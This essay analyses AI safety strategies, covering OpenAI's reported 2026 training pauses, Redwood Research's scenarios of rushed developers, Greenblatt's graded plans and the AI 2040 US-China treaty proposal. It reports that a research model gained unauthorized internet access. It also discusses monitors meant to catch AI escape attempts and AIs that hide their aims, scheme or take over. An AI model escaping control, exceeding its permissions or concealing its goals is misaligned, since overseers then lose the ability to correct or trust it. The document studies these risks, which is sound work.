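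For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. It also postponed its largest planned training run and gave no date for restarting it. Many other experiments with Astra had to wait until they met the new security standard.

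Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time that OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety, and noted that the company's framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical level. This is good evidence that a voluntary promise can affect what a company does. But the Hugging Face breach had also given OpenAI an urgent reason to stop, so the promise may not fully explain the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework because its models had begun to reach the framework's limits. OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September, five weeks after the first warning.

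The next pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later described how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by 18 November.

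In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before similar hacking abilities became widely available. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI judged that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear whether the model was better at finding them in practice. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

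The table compares these delays with the year that Yudkowsky expected a careful project to need at a minimum.

| Decision | What stopped or waited | Length | Share of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Some training of models meant for release | 2 weeks | 4% |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 1.6 weeks | 3% |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | The next public release | At most 7 weeks | At most 13% |
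| Restricting Mythos Preview | Public access to a model of that class | 6–10 weeks | 11–19% |

OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days. A year is nearly 15 times as long, and the two-year lead Yudkowsky wanted is 29 times as long. The longer delays in the table affected releases, and a company can continue its research during a release delay.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because during these pauses it mainly wanted better isolation and monitoring, not a solution to alignment, and engineers can make real progress on those in weeks. It also stopped without waiting for its competitors. Twenty-five days is more than a quarter of a three-month lead, so the pauses may have put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and OpenAI says the extra security cost it a great deal. Its motives may have been mixed, however, because a pause in training can free computers for customers. *OpenAI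 seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

OpenAI doesn't seem to think it could stop for much longer on its own. Altman told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, and later that month he addressed the United Nations Security Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). In the policy paper that described the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote that controlling the pace of AI would require laboratories to act together and governments to change their incentives. Anthropic had come to a similar conclusion in February. Both companies will take some precautions alone, but they think the longest and most expensive ones need everyone's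 cooperation.

### A developer who waits and one who hurries

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought planners should prepare for companies much less cautious than these plans assumed. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he worried that too much safety work focused on "overly optimistic scenarios where a responsible developer has a substantial lead".

He describes several kinds of developer. The most careful one waits for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. He usually takes this to mean less than a 1% chance that the company's AIs escape during their first year of use, and less than a 5% chance if the AIs try hard to get around its safety measures. A "rushed reasonable" developer wants to be careful but is too hurried to do it well. A "rushed unreasonable" one is bad at safety and unwilling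 to put much effort into it. In the worst case, the developer is fighting a war for survival and considers losing to its enemy as bad as losing control of its AI.

Shlegeris focuses on a rushed, unreasonable company where ten employees are seriously worried about misaligned AI. They have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and little influence. If their safety measures slow anyone else down, the company will remove them.

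Suppose that the most careful developer and the rushed company both discover that a new model might escape. The careful developer keeps the model switched off until it has a convincing argument that it can contain the model. At the rushed company, the ten employees can't order anyone to stop, and checking every action before the model takes it would annoy their colleagues. They might instead set up a system that reads the model's records afterwards and warns them if something looks wrong. This could catch an escape attempt that takes several days, but it would probably miss one that takes five minutes.

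One commenter, drawing on experience at Google, doubted that even this was realistic, because almost every useful safety measure makes someone's work harder. The commenter thought the ten might get 0.3% of the computing power. Shlegeris replied that Google's systems were more complicated than most, but agreed that some of the ten would need political skills that are unusual among safety researchers.

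In the second half of 2026, OpenAI was more careful than this imagined company. It stopped valuable training runs, and its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. That was less than 20% of OpenAI's total computing power, but ten people with little influence could hardly have obtained that much.

OpenAI was not waiting for full safety cases either. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, said that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI most closely matches Shlegeris's rushed reasonable developer, though it could change and other companies may be less careful.

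Shlegeris suggests that if the leading developer turns out to be irresponsible, careful companies behind it should perhaps put less effort into making their own products safe and more into safety research that the leader can easily adopt. Careful people might then do more good by making safety measures so easy to use that even a careless winner would use them than by trying to finish first, which is how a careful project protected the world in the older plans.

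## Which assumptions the plans could not do without

By late 2026 the leading AI companies appeared to be only months ahead of their rivals, and when they stopped work for safety, they started again within weeks. The planners had hoped for much longer leads and pauses. But a plan can still work without one of its assumptions if something else can serve the same purpose.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* uses a safety plan from Google to show why it matters whether an assumption can be replaced. The essay lists eight conditions that must all be true for the plan to work. One of them can be met in any of three ways. The plan relies on an early AI to get the process started, and this can work if developers can align that AI, if they can easily spot its misalignment, or if it doesn't need to be aligned.

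Alternatives like these make a large difference to a plan with seven assumptions. If each assumption independently has an 80% chance of holding, all seven hold only 21% of the time. If there is also a 50% chance of replacing each one that fails, the chance that every assumption either holds or is replaced is 48%.

In the table below, "required" means that the plan could not work without the assumption. "Helpful" means that the plan could still work without it but would be less likely to, and "not needed" means that the plan already contains a replacement for it.

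| Assumption | Singularity Institute | Bostrom | DeepMind | OpenAI | MIRI | Yudkowsky's six requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lead | Helpful | Not needed | Required | Helpful | Required | Required |
| Ample time | Required | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Required | Helpful |
| Security and secrecy | Required | Required | Required | Helpful | Required | Required |
| Cautious command | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
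| Sufficient resources | Helpful | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Technical understanding | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| One action that ends the danger | Required | Helpful | Helpful | Not needed | Required | Required |

Some of these entries depend on what the planners believed. The Singularity Institute's plan needed only a short lead and little money because Yudkowsky expected safety to add little work. Bostrom wanted the main rivals to join forces, so none of them had to be far ahead of the others. OpenAI's founders hoped that many AIs of similar ability would keep one another in check, which would make a pivotal act unnecessary. If the founders were wrong, OpenAI's plan needed a pivotal act as much as MIRI's did.

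### Taking the assumptions away

Three of the plans fail without a large lead. DeepMind can't keep the field to itself, MIRI's deliberately limited AGI faces competition from an unrestricted rival, and Yudkowsky's careful project loses to one that skips the extra work. An agreement to slow down could replace the lead, as could Christiano's competitive alignment methods if researchers found any.

A lead is a poor substitute for ample time because it adds only its own length. If the leading project could build AGI in three years but needed ten to solve alignment, a two-year lead would give it five years before a rival built AGI. An agreement that stopped everyone for a decade would give it 13. The Singularity Institute and MIRI both planned years of theoretical work before building anything, so their plans would fail if AGI came early, even if they were ahead.

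Without secrecy, rivals can copy the leader's work. OpenAI's promise depends least on secrecy, since keeping it requires laboratories to see one another's progress. Rivals could also make secrecy less important by agreeing on what they may build and checking that everyone complies. They could then publish most of their research, which would leave much less to steal.

A project that lacks resources can get them from a rich owner or a government. But whoever pays usually wants control, as DeepMind found with Google, so a project funded this way may no longer be run by cautious people.

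Other safeguards can only partly replace cautious leaders. A regulator or a rival government can stop reckless leaders if it knows what they are doing and has power over them. Otherwise, safety depends on what a few worried employees can get permission to do, the situation Shlegeris described in *Ten people on the inside*.

If the first AGI can't stop later ones, the plans of the Singularity Institute, MIRI and Yudkowsky would protect the world from only the first project. Governments could protect it from the others by regulating every project. A cheap alignment method might also do this if nearly everyone used it.

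Even if the people building an AGI delay the decision or ask someone more capable to do the research, somebody has to learn how to align the system before they switch it on, unless they are very lucky.

Because the lead, secrecy and command depend on one another, a project can easily waste a long lead, as three imaginary cases show:

| Project | Original lead | Lost through leaks | Share of the rest spent on safety | Time spent on safety |
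|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 24 months | 18 months | 50% | 3 months |
| Reckless | 24 months | None | 10% | 2.4 months |
| Careful but close to its rivals | 6 months | None | 100% | 6 months |

The project with the shortest lead spends the most time on safety. Whether six months of safety work is enough depends on how well the project's researchers understand the system, not on its security or their good intentions.

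### How much danger each loss adds

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, estimated what happens as the favorable conditions disappear. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations with less and less political will.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Governments, through strong international cooperation |
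| B | 1–3 years | The US government |
| C | 2–9 months | The leading company, by using up its lead |
| D | Almost none | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power |
| E | None to speak of | Almost nobody |

He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody can test them, but the order of the plans is informative. From A to C, the main change is that developers have less time, while the move to D removes cautious leadership. A company in Plan D could have the same lead as one in Plan C but use it to make its AI more powerful.

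Greenblatt still concluded that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D. That makes sense if they are much more likely than Plan A. Cutting the risk in a situation by ten percentage points reduces the overall risk by five points if the situation has a 50% chance of happening, but by only half a point if it has a 5% chance.

Greenblatt later helped write *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. A supplementary roadmap for the weaker Plan C case assumes that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders are willing to slow down for several months. These are less demanding versions of two of the old assumptions.

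Under the roadmap, the company keeps improving its AI until the AI could take over both AI research and safety work. The company then pauses, uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy, and hands it control of further development. It waits this long to pause because a more capable AI can speed up safety research more. If AI doubles the speed of safety research at an early stage and makes it ten times faster at a later one, a three-month pause produces six months' worth of research at the early stage and 30 months' worth at the later one. But waiting also means the company has to work for longer with a capable AI that may be hiding its aims.

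After the handover, somebody still has to deal with the other projects. The AIs might find an alignment method cheap enough for everyone to use, stay ahead of every competitor, help bring in regulation, or sabotage the competitors. If sabotage or regulation ended the danger for good, it would be what MIRI calls a pivotal act.

Another option is for the company to stop improving its AI, let competitors overtake it, and give its safety research to whoever finishes first. This resembles OpenAI's promise, but applies even if the winner isn't careful. The roadmap says that chief executives would probably refuse and that the winner might not use the research properly.

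The closest recent equivalent to the old plans for a careful project comes from writers who recommend it only for people who can't get anything better. Even with a responsible leader, they considered takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome. They also expected real companies to do something much less reasonable than their plan.

### An agreement in place of a lead

The main scenario in *AI 2040*, which aims for a better outcome, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but the economy is still growing by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the proposal as slowing everything down, which readers could easily take to include the economy.

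Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the United States and China could make a deal without trusting each other in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). With details that Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, gave in an interview, it would work roughly like this:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
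2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records help with the rest. The authors expect to find 98.5% of them.
3. They put the chips in data centres that both countries can monitor.
4. AI companies publish how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
5. Development continues at a controlled pace until the mid-2030s, when AIs match the best human experts. Everyone then stops, and huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside data centres designed to hold them even if they are hostile.
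6. If researchers solve alignment, development continues, and the scenario reaches superintelligence in 2040. If they don't, the pause goes on.

The agreement replaces most of what the plans assumed a single careful project would have. It provides time for research, so no project needs a lead over its rivals. Research is open to everyone, so it doesn't need guarding, and rivals and the public can object if a company's leaders become reckless. Inspections replace the pivotal act. The agreement can't replace technical understanding, but it gives researchers more time to acquire it.

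80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would still be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it did. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that humanity adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Cheap new algorithms

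Controls on large data centres do little to stop the spread of ideas. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough for a superhuman AI to run on modest hardware. Inspectors would then have to find every computer able to run it. The commenter wanted governments to restrict who could learn and share such research, as the United States has done with radar and nuclear weapons, which is almost the opposite of publishing everything.

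The authors answered that Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress. Regulators can ban research that looks dangerous, and a company has less reason to seek discoveries it must share with competitors. But academics regularly publish discoveries for the credit. Another participant said that Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, conceded on a podcast that the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

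The authors also worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe, though they were open to restrictions given enough political support and a way to limit the harm. Another participant worried instead that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out.

Kokotajlo has a more general reply to people who fear small hidden projects. If a project with a tiny share of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the biggest companies could get there in a few months, so racing would be even more dangerous than it looks. That is a good argument for preferring the agreement to a race, but it doesn't address the risk that an academic publishes the dangerous algorithm in the eighth year of the agreement, when the monitored projects have stopped and alignment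 is still unsolved.

### If the treaty breaks down

Alexander says the main reason to finish within a decade or two is that treaties are weak. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. By his count, the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Plan A would also leave the world with far more computing power than it has today. Kokotajlo accepts that companies might restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much. If progress were proportional to computing power, a takeoff that would have taken a year before the deal would take about five weeks with ten times as much and less than four days with a hundred times as much. Real research has other bottlenecks, but even a much smaller speedup would leave little time to react.

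The proposed solution is to ensure that the new computers don't outlast the agreement. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country could move against its rival's data centres, and the owner would destroy the chips to keep its rival from getting them.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether this threat would work. Nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can show whether missiles are in the air. With AI, a government would have to decide whether to wreck its own economy because a panel of experts, who often disagree, thought a research project had become too dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also start the destruction just to weaken its rival.

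Kokotajlo wants the cost to be enormous so that governments use the threat only against something worse. He admits that the cost might deter them from acting if the danger seemed small, but argues that the world would still have had several more years to study AI and criticise the companies' safety arguments. This defence is weaker if the later race is also much faster.

Others would prefer fewer chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought suggested letting software improve while limiting computing power, so that a broken deal couldn't release a huge stock of idle computers. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative, but pointed out that algorithms, unlike data centres, can't be destroyed. More chips would also let companies use an alignment method that needed ten times as much computing power.

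A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion went further and proposed dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, and their equipment. Rebuilding the industry and training leading AIs again might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate a new treaty. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter far more if everyone else had given theirs up. The participant replied that the chips would probably wear out after about five years, and that two governments willing to blow up their own factories would bomb such a project if they found it.

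### Agreeing on the deal and running it

The United States and China may not want the same deal. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it American research and time to catch up, which are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. An agreement that kept the United States far ahead would look like containment to China.

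China may also feel no need for an agreement. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and says China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other industries. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The side that is behind usually has more reason to want one, but that helps only if the side that is ahead still sees enough danger to accept.

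The authors worry less about cheating and give a hidden Chinese project less than a 10% chance of winning in their scenario. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China could gain from cheating even if the hidden project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States.

Once the deal is in force, the two countries have no formal way to settle disputes about what is safe. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AIs that keep learning while they work, American regulators want to ban this, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until China agrees. Critics thought it strange to ask governments to sign such a deal. Kokotajlo said the team would welcome a better procedure, and that even this one is better than a race in which neither side can see what the other is doing.

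His greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. A participant in the announcement's discussion imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the AI has also become more intelligent, but the American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to deal with. Months later, tests suggest that the technique makes AIs more likely to scheme against their users, but companies in several countries have already copied it. The participant trusted governments to control factories much more than to judge new algorithms.

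The authors' own role-playing games show a related problem. About ten of them began with the United States and China interested in a Plan A deal, and these went much better on average than games that began with a race. But in roughly two of these, governments restricted computing power for several years without using the time to understand the systems, and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

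### Whether alignment would have failed anyway

Even if DeepMind had kept a five-year lead, leaked nothing, stayed independent and had a pivotal act ready, it would still have needed to align its AGI. If it couldn't, cautious leaders would have kept the system switched off until the lead ran out.

MIRI's main project failed, which suggests that this could easily have happened. But MIRI was a small group testing one approach, and a company with thousands of researchers might have done better.

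Kokotajlo expects slow progress for several reasons. A clever misaligned AI could hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so researchers can't simply build a system, see what goes wrong and fix it. They might also have to start again whenever the basic design of AI changed, and safer methods might take longer to train. He thinks alignment would probably take more than a year. He doubts that a decade would be enough if only humans did the research, but thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people.

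If he is right, most of the six plans would have failed for technical reasons even with everything else in place, because they relied on a limited number of human researchers. The two-year lead that Yudkowsky treated as a minimum would have been far too short.

Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), asks what researchers could have learned in a 2023 pause that would have made Claude Mythos safe. He thinks alignment has improved alongside AI's abilities because customers want systems they can control, and he expects this to continue. His question is a serious objection to plans that put all the theory first, since researchers in 2023 had no system like Mythos to study. It is a weaker objection to Plan A, which builds expert-level AIs before its long pause. Customers can also reward an AI for being helpful without finding out what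 it would do if it could escape.

Nate Soares doubts Plan A for almost the opposite reason. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers, when he thinks the right one is to stop using anything like modern methods. If he is right, a longer pause could make a project more confident without making it safer. Wei Dai had a similar fear about the Singularity Institute.

Soares therefore sees Plan A mainly as a possible route to a complete shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S. The agreement might produce evidence alarming enough to make governments stop. A shutdown removes the need to understand alignment for as long as it lasts. *A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* says a shutdown would be preferable if the treaty were stable and more capable AIs wouldn't help much with safety, but warns that even a well-run shutdown could collapse within about a decade.

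People would also need something useful to do with the extra time. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thought humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and wanted to use a long shutdown to make people more intelligent. Kokotajlo thought that making the whole population much more intelligent within 30 years was almost impossible, and that a smaller group of very clever people might simply build superintelligence faster.
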